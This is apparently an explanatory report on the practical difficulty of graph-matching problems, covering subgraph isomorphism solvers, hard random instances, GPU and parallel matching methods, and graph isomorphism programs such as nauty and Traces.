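Gipson ran the new solver on eight threads of an AMD EPYC workstation, but the preprint does not state how many threads the other solvers used. Eight threads could account for at most about an eightfold difference, far less than the largest gaps in the table. The preprint also gives the time limit as 1,000 seconds in some places and six hours in others. These are Gipson's own results, and they would be more convincing if someone else repeated them.

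Gipson reports solving all 25 instances of a wider test set, while FASTiso, Glasgow and LAD solved 18 each and VF2 solved 11. Gipson's new method writes the problem as linear inequalities, which Google's general-purpose solver, OR-Tools CP-SAT, then tries to solve. The method uses one yes-or-no variable for each pair of a pattern vertex and a target vertex, so finding a 30-vertex pattern in a 150-vertex target takes 4,500 variables. Each inequality expresses a rule, such as "if a neighbour of pattern vertex 1 is matched to target vertex C, then vertex 1 must be matched to a neighbour of C".

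The preprint also develops a theory based on lattices (regular grids of points), but the timed runs did not use it. Gipson notes that the inequalities match ones from earlier work. The good results are therefore probably due in large part to CP-SAT, which records the dead ends it finds and reasons about all the inequalities together.

The last knight's tour shows why this helps. The pattern is a ring with one vertex for each square, and all its vertices look alike, so checks based on degree rule out almost nothing. Gipson found a square on the board next to three others with only two usable moves each. A tour must use both moves at each of those three squares, so it would need three moves at the square they share. No tour exists, because a tour uses only two moves at any square. The contradiction is simple once the solver combines these requirements, but LAD, Glasgow, VF2 and FASTiso all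 ran out of time.

### Making hard random instances

Many older benchmarks were too easy to reveal such failures. Their designers usually made the pattern by taking a random piece of the target and renumbering its vertices, so a match always existed. McCreesh and colleagues generated the pattern and target independently, so some instances had a match and some did not. They fixed the number of vertices in each graph and joined each pair of vertices with a fixed probability, the graph's density.

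One experiment with the non-induced version used patterns with 20 vertices and targets with 150 vertices and a density of 0.4. As the pattern's density rose from 0 to 1, the instances went from always having a match to never having one. Such a change within a narrow range is called a phase transition.

An estimate of the average number of matches predicts where it occurs. Let p and t be the numbers of pattern and target vertices, and let d_p and d_t be the two densities. There are t × (t − 1) × ... × (t − p + 1) possible assignments. The pattern has about d_p × p(p − 1)/2 edges, and each lands on a target edge with probability d_t. The expected number of matches is therefore

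t × (t − 1) × ... × (t − p + 1) × d_t^(d_p × p(p − 1)/2).

For this experiment, the first part is 8.8 × 10^42, and each pattern edge multiplies the result by 0.4. The expected number falls to one at about 108 edges, or a density of 0.57. The table compares the formula with what McCreesh and colleagues observed.

| Pattern density | Expected number of matches | Instances with a match |
|---|---|---|
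| 0.44 | about 5 billion | all |
| 0.55 | about 23 | roughly half |
| 0.67 | about 0.00000002 | none |

At a density of 0.55, only about half the instances have a match, but the average is 23 matches per instance because some have a great many. The prediction is less accurate for very sparse and very dense patterns. For example, if a pattern has several isolated vertices, swapping them turns one match into many, so the average can be high even when most instances have none.

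The search was easy for sparse patterns, fairly easy for dense ones, and hardest near the transition. Sparse patterns have so many matches that a solver soon finds one. Dense patterns have none, but a solver reaches a contradiction after placing only a few vertices. Near the transition, a solver can often place many vertices before it finds that the rest do not fit.

We can estimate how much work this causes by applying the same formula to part of the pattern. At the predicted transition, ten typical vertices of the 20-vertex pattern have about 300 billion matches in the target, while the whole pattern has about one. If the pattern's density is 0.9 instead, no part of a typical pattern has more than about 45 million matches. At Glasgow's speed of 300,000 calls a second, trying 300 billion partial matches would take 11 days, but Glasgow's filtering and choice of order let it solve nearly all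 the instances within 1,000 seconds.

By the same estimate, the largest number of partial matches for a 30-vertex pattern at its own transition is about 8 × 10^16, some 280,000 times as many as for 20 vertices. Each additional pattern vertex therefore multiplies the work by about 3.5, so a computer 1,000 times faster can handle patterns only five or six vertices larger. Real solvers avoid most of these partial matches, so their growth rate may differ, but Glasgow, LAD and VF2 all had a band of very hard instances near the transition.

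### Why the induced version is different

The induced version forbids extra edges, so a sparse pattern is no longer easy to place in a dense target. In the extreme case, a pattern with at least two vertices and no edges cannot occur as an induced subgraph of a complete graph.

McCreesh and colleagues found two phase transitions when the pattern had 10 vertices and the target had 150. There were no matches when the pattern was much denser or much sparser than the target. With 20 or 30 pattern vertices, the two regions without matches merged, so there were almost no matches when both graphs had medium density.

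Chatterjee and Diaconis (2021), in *Isomorphisms Between Random Graphs*, proved how sharply matches disappear when both densities are one half. Each pair of pattern vertices then agrees with its place in the target with probability one half. For n pattern vertices and N target vertices, the expected number of matches is roughly N^n / 2^(n(n − 1)/2). This equals one when

n = 2 log₂ N + 1.

For N = 150, the limit is 15.46, so a random pattern of 15 vertices almost always occurs in the target and one of 16 almost never does. Solver developers had already seen this in tests. Doubling the number of target vertices raises the limit by only two pattern vertices, and even a random target of 10,000 vertices is very unlikely to contain a random pattern of 28 or more.

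For a 20-vertex pattern in a 150-vertex target, medium density is well past the point where matches disappear. Non-induced instances became easier again beyond that point, but induced instances stayed hard for Glasgow, LAD, VF2 and VF3 across the whole middle region of densities.

To test whether these solvers had a common weakness, McCreesh and colleagues translated smaller instances, with 75 target vertices, into logical formulas, linear inequalities and clique problems, and ran solvers for each. The middle region remained hard for all of them. The clique translation treats edges and non-edges in the same way, so difficulty in combining the two could not explain the clique result.

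Constrainedness predicts the hard region better than distance from the transition. It equals 1 − log(expected matches) / log(possible assignments), so it is 1 when the expected number of matches is one. Instances close to 1 tend to be hard. For a 20-vertex pattern and a 150-vertex target, it is about 1.33 when both densities are 0.5, and about 4 when the pattern density is 0.9 and the target density is 0.1. Both kinds of instance almost never have a match, but at medium density each placement rules out fewer of the remaining options, so a solver takes longer to prove that there is none.

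### Why larger real graphs can be easier

Real graphs usually have features that help a solver tell their vertices apart. Some vertices have hundreds of edges and others have one, and many applications also label the vertices. If 150 target vertices are divided evenly among 20 labels, each pattern vertex starts with only seven or eight candidates instead of 150. There are then at most about 3 × 10^17 ways to assign 20 pattern vertices, instead of 9 × 10^42, before the solver looks at any edges.

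In a random graph without labels, most vertices have a similar number of edges and similar surroundings, so solvers can rule out few candidates at the start. McCreesh and colleagues also tried random graphs in which every vertex had the same number of edges. Degree checks then removed no candidates at the start, but the results were much the same. Distance checks had little or no effect on the hard random instances, although they were very useful on real graphs.

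The researchers write that these hard instances have a very particular structure that is unlikely to arise naturally. The number of vertices is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. A solver may handle a labelled pattern in a target of 10,000 vertices with hardly any search, yet fail on an unlabelled pattern of 30 vertices in a target of 150.

### The dispute over indexing in graph databases

Many graph databases search in two stages, known as filter and verify. They build an index of simple features in advance, such as whether a graph contains at least two red vertices. When a query arrives, they discard every graph that lacks a feature the query requires and run a subgraph isomorphism solver on the rest.

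The designers reasoned that because subgraph isomorphism is NP-complete, each run of the solver must be slow. Several papers estimated the total time as the time to search the index plus a roughly constant time for each remaining graph. By this formula, the way to speed up a query is to discard as many graphs as possible.

McCreesh and colleagues argue that the time per graph varies widely. If an index can rule out a graph, a short proof must exist that the graph contains no match, and a solver with domains should find that proof almost immediately. For example, if the pattern has two red vertices and the target has one, all-different reasoning detects the problem before any search. The index then saves only the time it takes to start the solver. They conclude that filtering "cannot be beneficial when paired with any reasonable subgraph isomorphism algorithm".

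They tested this on four collections that researchers often use to evaluate such databases. They deliberately used a very simple solver with no index, built from standard parts of the Gecode constraint programming toolkit. The table gives the number of recursive calls for the hardest instance in each collection.

| Collection | Stored graphs | Simple constraint solver | VF2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules (AIDS) | 40,000 | 287 | 168,569 |
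| Protein contact maps (PCM) | 200 | 23 | 6,476,072 |
| Protein interaction networks (PPI) | 20 | 23 | 2,913 |
| DNA, RNA and proteins (PDBS) | 600 | 3,161 | 31,189 |

To find out which parts of the solver mattered, the researchers also stopped it from placing the vertex with the fewest candidates first and from detecting that a vertex had no candidates left before reaching it. Three of the four collections then became extremely hard, with many instances still unsolved after hundreds of millions of calls. Renumbering the vertices sometimes made a hard instance easy again. Other researchers had reported large gains from renumbering, which McCreesh and colleagues attributed to the weakness of the underlying solver.

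These results are strong evidence that NP-completeness did not make the test collections hard. The evidence against indexing is weaker, because the experiment counted recursive calls and did not compare the running times of complete databases with and without an index. The simple solver needed up to 12 milliseconds for one molecule, so scanning 40,000 molecules would take eight minutes if every one were that slow. The solver took up to 30 seconds on some of the largest PDBS graphs, because its general-purpose data structures handled large targets poorly.

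An index could still save time by avoiding many short runs or by reducing how much the system reads from disk. McCreesh and colleagues acknowledge that setting up domains is relatively slow when most instances are trivial. They suggest storing some of this preparation in advance, or running a quick solver such as VF2 first and a stronger one only if the first fails. However, some indexes take hours to build and need more space than the graphs themselves.

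An NP-completeness proof concerns only the worst case, but researchers still sometimes treat it as evidence that practical instances will be hard. In *Position Spaces and Graphs*, Assaf, Davot and colleagues (2026) study graphs that describe how words line up in rows and columns on a page. They prove that finding an induced pattern in such graphs is NP-complete, and use this to justify heuristic methods (rules of thumb). Only tests on real pages can show how hard the problem is on ordinary documents.

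### Have newer solvers moved the boundary?

Newer solvers are much faster on some instances. In Gipson's tests, FASTiso took 0.06 seconds on a benchmark instance that Glasgow, LAD and VF2 could not solve in six hours. But FASTiso failed on nine of the 12 knight's tours, while LAD solved ten. Because solvers fail on different instances, running several can be better than running one. McCreesh and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Kotthoff, McCreesh and Solnon that found such combinations useful even with modern solvers.

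There is much less evidence of progress on hard random graphs. Gipson's results include only one instance from near the phase transition, and it has a match. Instances with a match tend to be easier and vary more in difficulty than those without, so Glasgow's time of 0.03 seconds could mean that this one was easy. A better test would run current solvers on many random instances across the range of densities, as McCreesh and colleagues did in 2018. By the rough estimate above, a solver would have to become about 3.5 times faster to handle one more pattern vertex in the same time, and about 280,000 times faster to go from 20 vertices to 30.

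## Why do graphics processors favour different graph-matching methods?

Graphics processors (GPUs) suit methods that apply the same simple step to many partial matches at once. A backtracking solver leaves most of a GPU idle because it works on one partial match at a time and each step depends on the result of the last. Methods built from database operations keep the chip busy, but they may have to store billions of partial matches.

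### Why backtracking leaves a GPU idle

The Nvidia H200, a GPU for data centres, has 16,896 arithmetic units. It runs threads (separate sequences of instructions) in groups of 32 called warps, and all threads in a warp carry out the same instruction at the same time.

Backtracking uses a GPU inefficiently when each thread in a warp runs its own search. One search may need to go deeper while another has reached a dead end and must go back. The warp cannot do both at once, so some threads wait while others work. The searches also read from scattered places in memory, but a GPU fetches data in blocks and works fastest when the threads in a warp read neighbouring addresses. Finally, one early placement may fail immediately while another leads to billions of partial matches, so most of the chip can sit idle while a few long searches finish.

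Designers can instead give a whole warp one partial match and let its 32 threads check 32 candidates at once. But most vertices in real networks have few neighbours. If there are only nine candidates, 23 threads are idle. *gMatch* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that between 40% and 71% of the threads were idle on average when matching random 12-vertex patterns on five real networks.

### Breadth-first matching and its memory cost

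Backtracking is a depth-first search, which extends one partial match as far as possible before trying another. A breadth-first search extends every partial match by one vertex, then extends all the results by another. The extensions in each round are small tasks that do not depend on each other, so a GPU can do thousands at once.

A depth-first search needs to store only the placements on its current path and the candidates it has yet to try, whereas a breadth-first search must store every partial match at the current level. At four bytes per vertex, the 300 billion ten-vertex partial matches estimated earlier for a hard random instance would take up 12 terabytes, about 80 times the H200's 144 gigabytes of memory.

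### Finding triangles by joining tables

Database software can do a breadth-first search using a join, which combines rows from two tables that have the same value in a chosen column. For example, the edge table for the earlier target graph has seven rows, each with its letters in alphabetical order: A–B, B–C, A–C, C–D, D–E, D–F and G–H.

To find triangles, the program first joins the edge table with itself, matching the end of one edge to the start of another. This gives five paths: A–B–C, A–C–D, B–C–D, C–D–E and C–D–F. It then joins these paths with the edge table again and keeps those whose two ends are connected by an edge. Only A–B–C remains, because the table contains A–C but no edge connecting the ends of any other path.

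The intermediate table was small here, but a vertex with many edges can make it very large. In an example from *Distributed Datalog at Scale with Worst-Case Optimal Joins* (2026), four edges lead into a vertex and four lead out, giving 16 paths through it. With 1,000 edges in and 1,000 out, there are a million paths, even if the graph contains no triangles.

A table of m edges can produce an intermediate table of about m^2 rows. Sun, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Worst-Case Optimal Datalog to GPUs*, compare this with the AGM bound, which limits the number of triangles to about m^1.5. A million edges could therefore produce about a trillion intermediate rows but at most about a billion triangles. At 12 bytes per row, the intermediate table could need 12 terabytes, while the list of triangles would need at most about 12 gigabytes.

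Worst-case-optimal joins avoid the large table by applying all the conditions on a vertex together. For the edge A–B, such a join looks for later letters adjacent to both A and B, and finds C. For A–C, it compares A's later neighbours, B and C, with C's only later neighbour, D. The two sets don't overlap, so the program never stores the path A–C–D.

About m^1.5 steps are enough to find the triangles in a graph with m edges if the program lists each edge only under the endpoint with fewer edges. If a vertex then has k others on its list, each of them has at least k edges, so k^2 cannot exceed 2m. With a million edges, no list has more than 1,414 entries. Comparing two such lists for every edge takes at most about three billion steps, against a trillion for the plain join. *Uplifting the Superpowers of Worst-Case-Optimal Join Algorithms* (2026) states more generally that any method that applies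 the three conditions one after another needs time proportional to m^2 in the worst case, while worst-case-optimal methods need about m^1.5, apart from logarithmic factors.

These joins save memory, but they bring back the problem of uneven work. A group of threads that has to process a vertex with a million neighbours can leave the rest of the GPU idle. Sun and colleagues' system measures the work in advance and divides it among the threads. It then counts the results before writing them, so that each thread has a set place to store its own. On program-analysis tasks, the system was on average 21 to 47 times faster than CPU systems of equivalent cost. The GPU engine in *XLOG* (2026) uses worst-case-optimal joins when a few vertices have most of the edges and ordinary joins when the edges are evenly spread.

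Ordinary joins can also slow down at such vertices. Many GPU programs store edges in a hash table, which places all the edges of one vertex close together. *Terascale Query Processing in the Browser* (Lu, Dyken and colleagues, 2026) describes a Facebook network in which one vertex has 1,043 outgoing edges. If 1,043 threads try to store these edges at once, they compete for the same places and may need more than half a million retries. Lu and colleagues sort the edges instead, which spreads the work more evenly.

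### How Δ-Motif builds large patterns

Joining one edge at a time takes many rounds when the pattern is large. *Δ-Motif* (Wang, Ginez and colleagues, 2025) uses bigger building blocks, called motifs, such as short paths and small rings. The program prepares a table of every copy of each motif in the target. The table of two-vertex paths is the edge table. Joining it with itself gives the three-vertex paths, and another join gives the four-vertex paths.

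To find a ring with vertices 0 to 5, the program can split it into the paths 2–3–4–5 and 5–0–1–2. It takes two copies of the table of four-vertex paths and joins the rows that match vertices 2 and 5 to the same target vertices. A filter then removes any row that uses a target vertex twice. For larger patterns, the program repeats the join and the filter until it has joined all the pieces.

The program uses VF2 to split the pattern, which takes less than 1% of the running time because the pattern and motifs are small. The rest of the work is standard joins, sorts, merges and filters, which existing libraries can run on a CPU or a GPU. The paper defines the problem as the induced version, but the steps it describes check only for required edges and repeated vertices. Those steps alone would find non-induced copies, which are what a quantum compiler needs.

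Wang and colleagues first searched for triangles in five networks with 69,000 to 268,000 vertices, including email, citation and co-author networks. VF2 took more than 200 seconds on most of them, and as long as 385. Δ-Motif took one or two seconds on an H200, 82 to 323 times faster than VF2.

The other main test used two kinds of grid that resemble the layouts of quantum chips. In a square grid, each vertex has at most four neighbours. A heavy-hex grid consists of hexagons with an extra vertex on each side, so each vertex has at most three neighbours. The patterns were random connected pieces of the grid, 200 for each size, and the programs had to find every match. The table shows how many times faster Δ-Motif was than VF2.

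| Target | Average, 20-vertex patterns | Average, 60-vertex patterns | Average, 100-vertex patterns | Largest, any pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-hex, 1,990 vertices | 3 | 14 | 13 | 211 |
| Heavy-hex, 4,485 vertices | 10 | 42 | 42 | 415 |
| Square, 1,600 vertices | 3 | 12 | 15 | 314 |
| Square, 3,600 vertices | 8 | 30 | 53 | 595 |

The 595-fold speed-up came from one 60-vertex pattern on the larger square grid, where the average speed-up was 30-fold. On a few small patterns, Δ-Motif was slower than VF2 because starting work on the GPU took longer than the search. Its speed-up was largest when there were many matches to find, since the GPU then had more rows to process in parallel.

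### How much of the gain comes from the GPU?

Wang and colleagues also ran Δ-Motif on a CPU, using 60-vertex patterns on the two larger grids. This version usually beat VF2 too, but by less than the GPU version, which was often 10 to 100 times faster than VF2. The CPU version used software libraries that mostly run on one core, so its advantage over VF2 comes from the method. Most of the GPU version's further gain comes from the hardware, but VF2 could not have used that hardware well. The choice of motifs also made Δ-Motif up to ten times faster than simpler choices did.

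The headline comparison is between a whole GPU and one core of a 64-core processor. If VF2 ran 64 times faster on all the cores, the largest speed-up would fall from 595 to about nine, and all the averages in the table would fall below one. VF2 is unlikely to scale perfectly, but an ordinary processor could clearly run it faster than the comparison suggests.

A better algorithm would also reduce the lead. GSI, an earlier breadth-first matcher, found the triangles in two to ten seconds on the same GPU. On the larger square grid with 20-vertex patterns, Δ-Motif was only twice as fast as GSI on average. With larger patterns, GSI either ran out of memory or did not finish in a reasonable time.

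For triangles, even one CPU core might be competitive. The largest network in the test has about 1.2 million edges, so the list-comparison method described above needs at most 3.5 billion steps, or under four seconds at a billion steps a second. The actual number of steps should be far lower because the average vertex has only about nine neighbours. Much of the 82- to 323-fold gain therefore probably comes from VF2's weakness at this task.

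The grid results are harder to judge because Wang and colleagues did not test Glasgow or LAD. These solvers can be thousands of times faster than VF2 on random graphs, but their advantage may be smaller on the grids, which are sparse and have connected patterns, so following neighbours already rules out most placements. A fairer comparison would run both solvers on every core of a CPU and have them find all the matches, as Δ-Motif does.

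### Making depth-first search suit a GPU

Most early GPU matchers used breadth-first search and often ran out of memory. Several later ones, including STMatch and T-DFS, therefore returned to depth-first search, but they still needed a lot of memory. STMatch reserves enough at each level of the search to hold all the neighbours of the target's best-connected vertex. In one simulated social network, that vertex has over four million neighbours, so each level needs about 16 megabytes for every warp. Chen and colleagues calculate that a five-vertex pattern would need more than 80 gigabytes, but their Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU has 24.

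The gMatch solver gives each thread one candidate to check and stores at most 32 candidates per level for each warp, which reduces the memory needed for the search to a few kilobytes per warp. When one partial match has too few candidates to occupy a warp, gMatch adds candidates from other partial matches, which cuts idle threads to below 5%. It can also start with a breadth-first search to create about a million partial matches, then divide these among the warps for depth-first search.

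Chen and colleagues tested nine patterns of up to five vertices on six unlabelled graphs with 22 million to 2.8 billion edges. Only gMatch finished every search. On the social network Friendster, which has 1.8 billion edges, gMatch took between four seconds and 47 minutes, depending on the pattern, while T-DFS and STMatch ran out of memory on all nine patterns.

The new design mainly made it possible to search larger graphs. On graphs that a simpler depth-first design could also handle, gMatch took only 16% to 24% less time for these small patterns. For 12-vertex patterns in labelled graphs, gMatch was on average 37 times faster than EGSM, another GPU matcher, on one network and 20 times faster on another. All these comparisons used the same GPU, so the improvement came from the programs.

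Methods that use more memory were still faster when the graph was small enough. For one pattern in the Orkut social network, a system called BEEP took 9.6 seconds and gMatch took more than 13 minutes. BEEP builds a table of which neighbours of a central vertex are adjacent to each other. This table grows with the square of the number of neighbours, and BEEP ran out of memory on the three largest graphs.

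### Backtracking on many CPU cores

CPU cores suit backtracking better than GPU threads do, because each core can follow its own instructions. A program divides the search among the cores and gives new work to any that finish early. In tests of the parallel matcher *HiPerMotif* (2025) on random graphs with close to a million edges, speed often rose almost in proportion to the number of threads. Speed rose less on smaller or denser graphs.

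Sharing work well among cores can greatly speed up the related problem of finding the largest clique in a graph. According to *A Review of Literature on Parallel Constraint Solving* (2018), McCreesh and Prosser found that several parallel clique solvers usually ran close to 64 times faster on 64 cores, and often faster than that. Speedups above 64 times are possible because a core working in another part of the search may find a large clique early, which lets all the cores skip branches that cannot beat it. The order of the search often mattered more than dividing the work evenly.

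Scaling is much harder when the graph is spread over several computers. In *Hunting the Needle*, Kogge, McMahon and Dysart searched for the only copy of a complex pattern in a graph with 38 million edges. Their fastest conventional program gained almost nothing from extra machines and became slower at 16. A search often has to follow an edge to a vertex stored on another machine, so software must send the work there. On an experimental computer that moves threads between machines in hardware, running time fell steadily with more machines. The conventional program used 3,550 processor cycles per edge, compared with 466 on the experimental computer. Kogge and colleagues attribute the whole difference to the software that manages work across machines, but the two systems also had different processors and code.

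### Which searches became practical?

A single consumer GPU can now find every copy of a pattern with up to five vertices in a graph with billions of edges. Chen and colleagues also tested gMatch on a payment network of 139 million users from the technology company ByteDance, where rings of three to five payments can indicate suspicious activity. By contrast, Δ-Motif can find patterns of up to 100 vertices in sparse grids with a few thousand vertices. It also completed layout selection for circuits of 30 to 70 qubits on a 156-qubit IBM quantum chip in well under a second.

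Large patterns in well-connected graphs remain difficult for join-based methods. Wang and colleagues found that larger motifs helped on the heavy-hex grid but could produce huge intermediate tables on the square grid, even though its vertices have at most four neighbours. Worst-case-optimal joins limit the size of these tables, but they cannot shorten the final list when a pattern has very many matches.

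GPUs have also done little to make hard random instances practical. At the growth rate estimated earlier for such instances, 64 cores with perfect scaling would add three vertices to the largest pattern a solver can handle, and a 595-fold speed-up would add only five.

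## How do other matching problems respond to more computing power?

Other matching problems benefit very differently from faster hardware. With 1,000 times more compute, a user can find the lowest-cost pairing between two lists ten times as long, or compare ordinary graphs hundreds of times as large. But for finding the largest structure that two unlabelled random graphs share, the same increase raises the limit only from 30 vertices to about 46, by a rough estimate.

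### Pairing two lists

The assignment problem is to pair the items of two equally long lists, such as workers and jobs, at the lowest total cost. The table gives the costs for three workers and three jobs.

| | Job X | Job Y | Job Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Ben | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Cara | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Always taking the remaining pair with the lowest value gives Ann job X, Cara job Z and Ben job Y, for a total of 18. The best assignment gives Ann job Y, Ben job X and Cara job Z, for a total of 14.

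Harold Kuhn's Hungarian method of 1955 finds the best answer without trying every pairing. It subtracts the smallest number in each row from the whole row, then does the same for each column. This lowers the total of every complete pairing by the same amount, so the best one stays the best. In this example, it subtracts 2, 3 and 6 from the rows, then 2 from column Y and 1 from column Z, or 14 in all. The best pairing now uses only zeros, and no other pairing can have a lower total because no number in the table is negative.

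Usually there are too few zeros at first, so the method adjusts the subtracted amounts to create new ones and rearranges earlier pairs to make room for another worker. Adding each worker takes about n^2 steps in modern versions, so the whole calculation takes about n^3, and 1,000 times more compute allows lists ten times as long. At a billion steps a second, lists of 10,000 items take about 17 minutes, and a machine 1,000 times faster could handle 100,000 items in the same time. But the cost table would grow from 400 megabytes to 40 gigabytes, so the machine might run out of memory first.

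The assignment problem is easy because the weight of each pair doesn't depend on the other pairs. Graph matching is harder because where a vertex can go depends on where its neighbours go. Graph solvers still use the assignment problem for some steps. For example, to check whether a vertex's neighbours can all go to different places, LAD solves an assignment problem in which each pair is either allowed or forbidden.

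### Comparing whole graphs by colour refinement

Graph isomorphism is the problem of deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their vertices. Chemists solve it to check whether a compound is already in a database. Two graphs with n vertices each have n! possible matchings, which is more than three million for ten vertices. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for the problem or proved it NP-complete.

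Most practical programs begin with colour refinement, which sorts vertices by their surroundings. In a tree with edges A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E, E–F and C–G, all seven vertices start with the same colour. After each round, two vertices share a colour only if they shared one before the round and had the same number of neighbours of each colour.

| Round | Groups of vertices with the same colour |
|---|---|
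| Start | ABCDEFG |
| 1 | C, BDE, AFG |
| 2 | C, B, D, E, G, AF |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F, G |

Round 1 separates the vertices by number of neighbours. In round 2, B, D and E separate because each has a different combination of neighbours, and G separates from A and F because its only neighbour is C. A and F separate in round 3 because their neighbours, B and E, now have different colours. If another graph produces the same seven colours, a program has to check only one matching instead of 5,040.

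*Average-case and smoothed analysis of graph isomorphism* (2022) reports that refinement takes about (n + m) log n steps on a graph with n vertices and m edges. If the number of edges grows in proportion to the number of vertices, 1,000 times more compute would increase the largest graph a machine can refine from a million vertices to about 680 million.

Refinement cannot split the vertices into groups when every vertex has the same number of neighbours. For example, every vertex has two neighbours both in a ring of six vertices and in two separate triangles. The program can then give one vertex its own colour and refine again. This produces groups of one, two, two and one vertices in the ring, but one, two and three in the triangles, which shows that the graphs differ.

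### How nauty and Traces search

Giving a vertex its own colour is a guess, and the program may have to try every vertex in the group. The guesses form a search tree, in which a branch ends when all vertices have different colours. According to *Search Problems in Trees with Symmetries* (2020), all the leading practical programs work this way, although the tree can be exponentially large in the worst case.

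In *Practical graph isomorphism, II*, McKay and Piperno (2013) explain how their programs nauty and Traces avoid searching most of the tree. The tree for the ring of six has 12 ends, because there are six choices for the first vertex and two for the next. All 12 give the same graph, since the ring has 12 symmetries. When nauty reaches two ends that give the same graph, it has found a symmetry and can skip branches that the symmetry makes equivalent to ones it has already searched.

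Traces searches the tree level by level. It keeps a record of each refinement and drops a branch as soon as its record is worse than the best on that level, often before the refinement is complete. It also follows one random path from each branch to the bottom to find symmetries early.

Both programs can renumber a graph's vertices in a standard way, so that isomorphic graphs become identical. A user with a million stored molecules can then look up a new one directly instead of comparing it with each of them.

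*Benchmark Graphs for Practical Graph Isomorphism* (Neuen and Schweitzer, 2017) reports that graph isomorphism programs easily handle ordinary graphs with tens of thousands of vertices, and that their running time grows almost linearly. *Engineering a Preprocessor for Symmetry Detection* (2023) tested programs that find symmetries on graphs from logic problems, some with tens of millions of vertices. Even with a time limit of only 60 seconds, Traces ran out of memory on some of the largest graphs.

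### Graphs that defeat the practical programs

The hardest known graphs for these programs use a small building block from Cai, Fürer and Immerman. It has four inner vertices and three pairs of outer vertices. A symmetry of the block can swap the vertices within two of the pairs at once, but not within just one pair or all three.

Many blocks can be linked into a network through their pairs. Crossing the two edges of one link gives a graph that is not isomorphic to the original, and crossing the edges of a second link makes it isomorphic again. The two types of graph differ only in whether the number of crossed links is odd or even. Colour refinement cannot distinguish them because it uses only each vertex's surroundings, which are the same in both.

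These networks have many symmetries, so programs can still skip most of the search. Neuen and Schweitzer therefore connected the blocks partly at random to make graphs they call shrunken multipedes, which almost certainly have no symmetries. In their tests, nauty took 19 seconds on one with 720 vertices and 7,447 seconds on one with 1,296. It could not solve one with 1,344 vertices in three hours.

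Judging from the two completed runs, the time doubles about every 67 vertices, so 1,000 times more compute would add about 670 vertices to the largest graph solvable in a given time. This estimate is rough because difficulty varies a lot between graphs of the same size. For ordinary graphs, though, the same increase in compute multiplies the largest solvable size by hundreds.

Running time also depends on the program. On a 756-vertex graph from Neuen and Schweitzer's comparison set, nauty took 485 seconds and Traces took 0.04 seconds on the same hardware. If computer performance doubles every two years, it would take about 27 years for faster hardware to give the same 12,000-fold speedup.

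The multipedes have a limit on the number of edges at each vertex, and in 1982 Eugene Luks found a polynomial-time algorithm for all graphs with such a limit. However, McKay and Piperno think the algorithms from this line of theory are very unlikely to be useful in practice.

### Babai's algorithm

In November 2015, László Babai announced a much faster algorithm for the general graph isomorphism problem. He and Luks had set the previous record in 1983 with an algorithm that took about e^√(n log n) steps. The new one takes about 2^((log n)^k) steps for some constant k, which is called quasi-polynomial time. This eventually grows faster than any fixed power of n, but far more slowly than the old bound. Babai withdrew the claim in January 2017 because of an error, but announced a repair five days later.

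According to Quanta Magazine, Babai's algorithm gives different colours to a few vertices in one graph and tries every choice of corresponding vertices in the other. After each choice, it refines the colours. If this splits the vertices into many small colour groups, few possible matchings remain. If most vertices keep the same colour, the algorithm uses another method to reduce the possibilities, which fails only when the graph contains a structure related to a Johnson graph.

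The vertices of a Johnson graph are all the selections of a given size from a set, such as all pairs of people in a group. Two selections are adjacent if they differ in one member. These graphs are so symmetrical that refinement reveals very little, but other methods handle them easily. Babai showed that they are the only obstacle, and so obtained an algorithm for all graphs.

The result had little effect on practice, mainly because most users had no slow cases to speed up. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson puts its immediate practical impact at "zero" in *Graph Matching in Theory and Practice*, an article in Communications of the ACM. McKay says in the same article that Babai's algorithm, programmed without changes, would be "hopelessly slow" compared with the best existing programs.

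A better growth rate may not help at practical sizes. Suppose k is 3, the first logarithm in the formulas is natural, the second is base 2, and there are no other constant factors. The new bound then falls below the old one only at about three million vertices, where both have nearly 3,000 digits. Typical running times could be much shorter than these worst-case bounds, but the bounds give a programmer no reason to replace nauty.

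In his blog post *G. Phi. Fo. Fum*, Aaronson guesses that a quasi-polynomial algorithm is better in practice than an n^50 one but worse than an n^2 one. For a quasi-polynomial algorithm that takes n^(log₂ n) steps, 1,000 times more compute raises the solvable size from 1,000 vertices to about 1,400. The same increase would take an n^2 algorithm from 1,000 vertices to about 32,000.

### Why colour refinement usually works

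In 1980, Babai, Erdős and Selkow showed that colour refinement gives every vertex its own colour in almost all graphs. But that result is about completely random graphs, and real graphs have structure. In *Smoothed analysis for graph isomorphism*, Anastos, Kwan and Moore (2024) start with any graph on n vertices and randomly add or remove edges between pairs of vertices. They prove that if each pair is changed with probability slightly above (log n)/n, colour refinement almost always gives every vertex its own colour.

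Refinement confuses two vertices only if their surroundings look the same at every distance. Random changes affect different surroundings in different ways, so refinement can then tell the two apart. Kwan says in *Hard in Theory, Easy in Practice* (Institute of Science and Technology Austria, 2024) that such a result shows that the bad inputs are rare, fragile or unstable. This helps explain why programs seldom receive them.

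The number of changes is small compared with the number of possible edges, but not always compared with the number of actual edges. A graph with 10,000 vertices needs about 46,000 changes among 50 million pairs. If the graph is sparse, each vertex would gain about nine new neighbours, which is more than the atoms in most molecules already have. Anastos and colleagues also give a modified algorithm for which the number of changes per vertex need not grow with the number of vertices. However, the theorem as stated requires about 50 changes per vertex, more than the simpler algorithm needs at any realistic size.

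The theorem is therefore stronger evidence about dense, irregular networks than about molecules or circuits. It also doesn't help mathematicians who study exactly regular structures, because changing the edges would destroy the structures they want to compare.

### The largest common subgraph

The maximum common subgraph problem is to find the largest graph that occurs in both of two given graphs. Chemists use it to find structures that two molecules share. Subgraph isomorphism is the special case of deciding whether the common part can be the whole pattern, so maximum common subgraph is at least as hard.

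In practice it is usually much harder, because a solver may leave out any vertex. In the earlier example, where the pattern was a triangle with a tail, LAD ruled out target vertex D for pattern vertex 1 because pattern vertices 2 and 3 would both have needed C. A common subgraph can leave out vertex 3 and still match the other three, with 1 on D, 2 on C and 4 on E. Checks based on the number of neighbours fail for the same reason.

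A pattern vertex with no candidates no longer ends a branch of the search, because the solver can leave that vertex unmatched and continue. The solver can abandon a branch only when it cannot lead to a larger match than the best one found so far. To prove that its answer is the largest, the solver has to rule out every other branch in this way.

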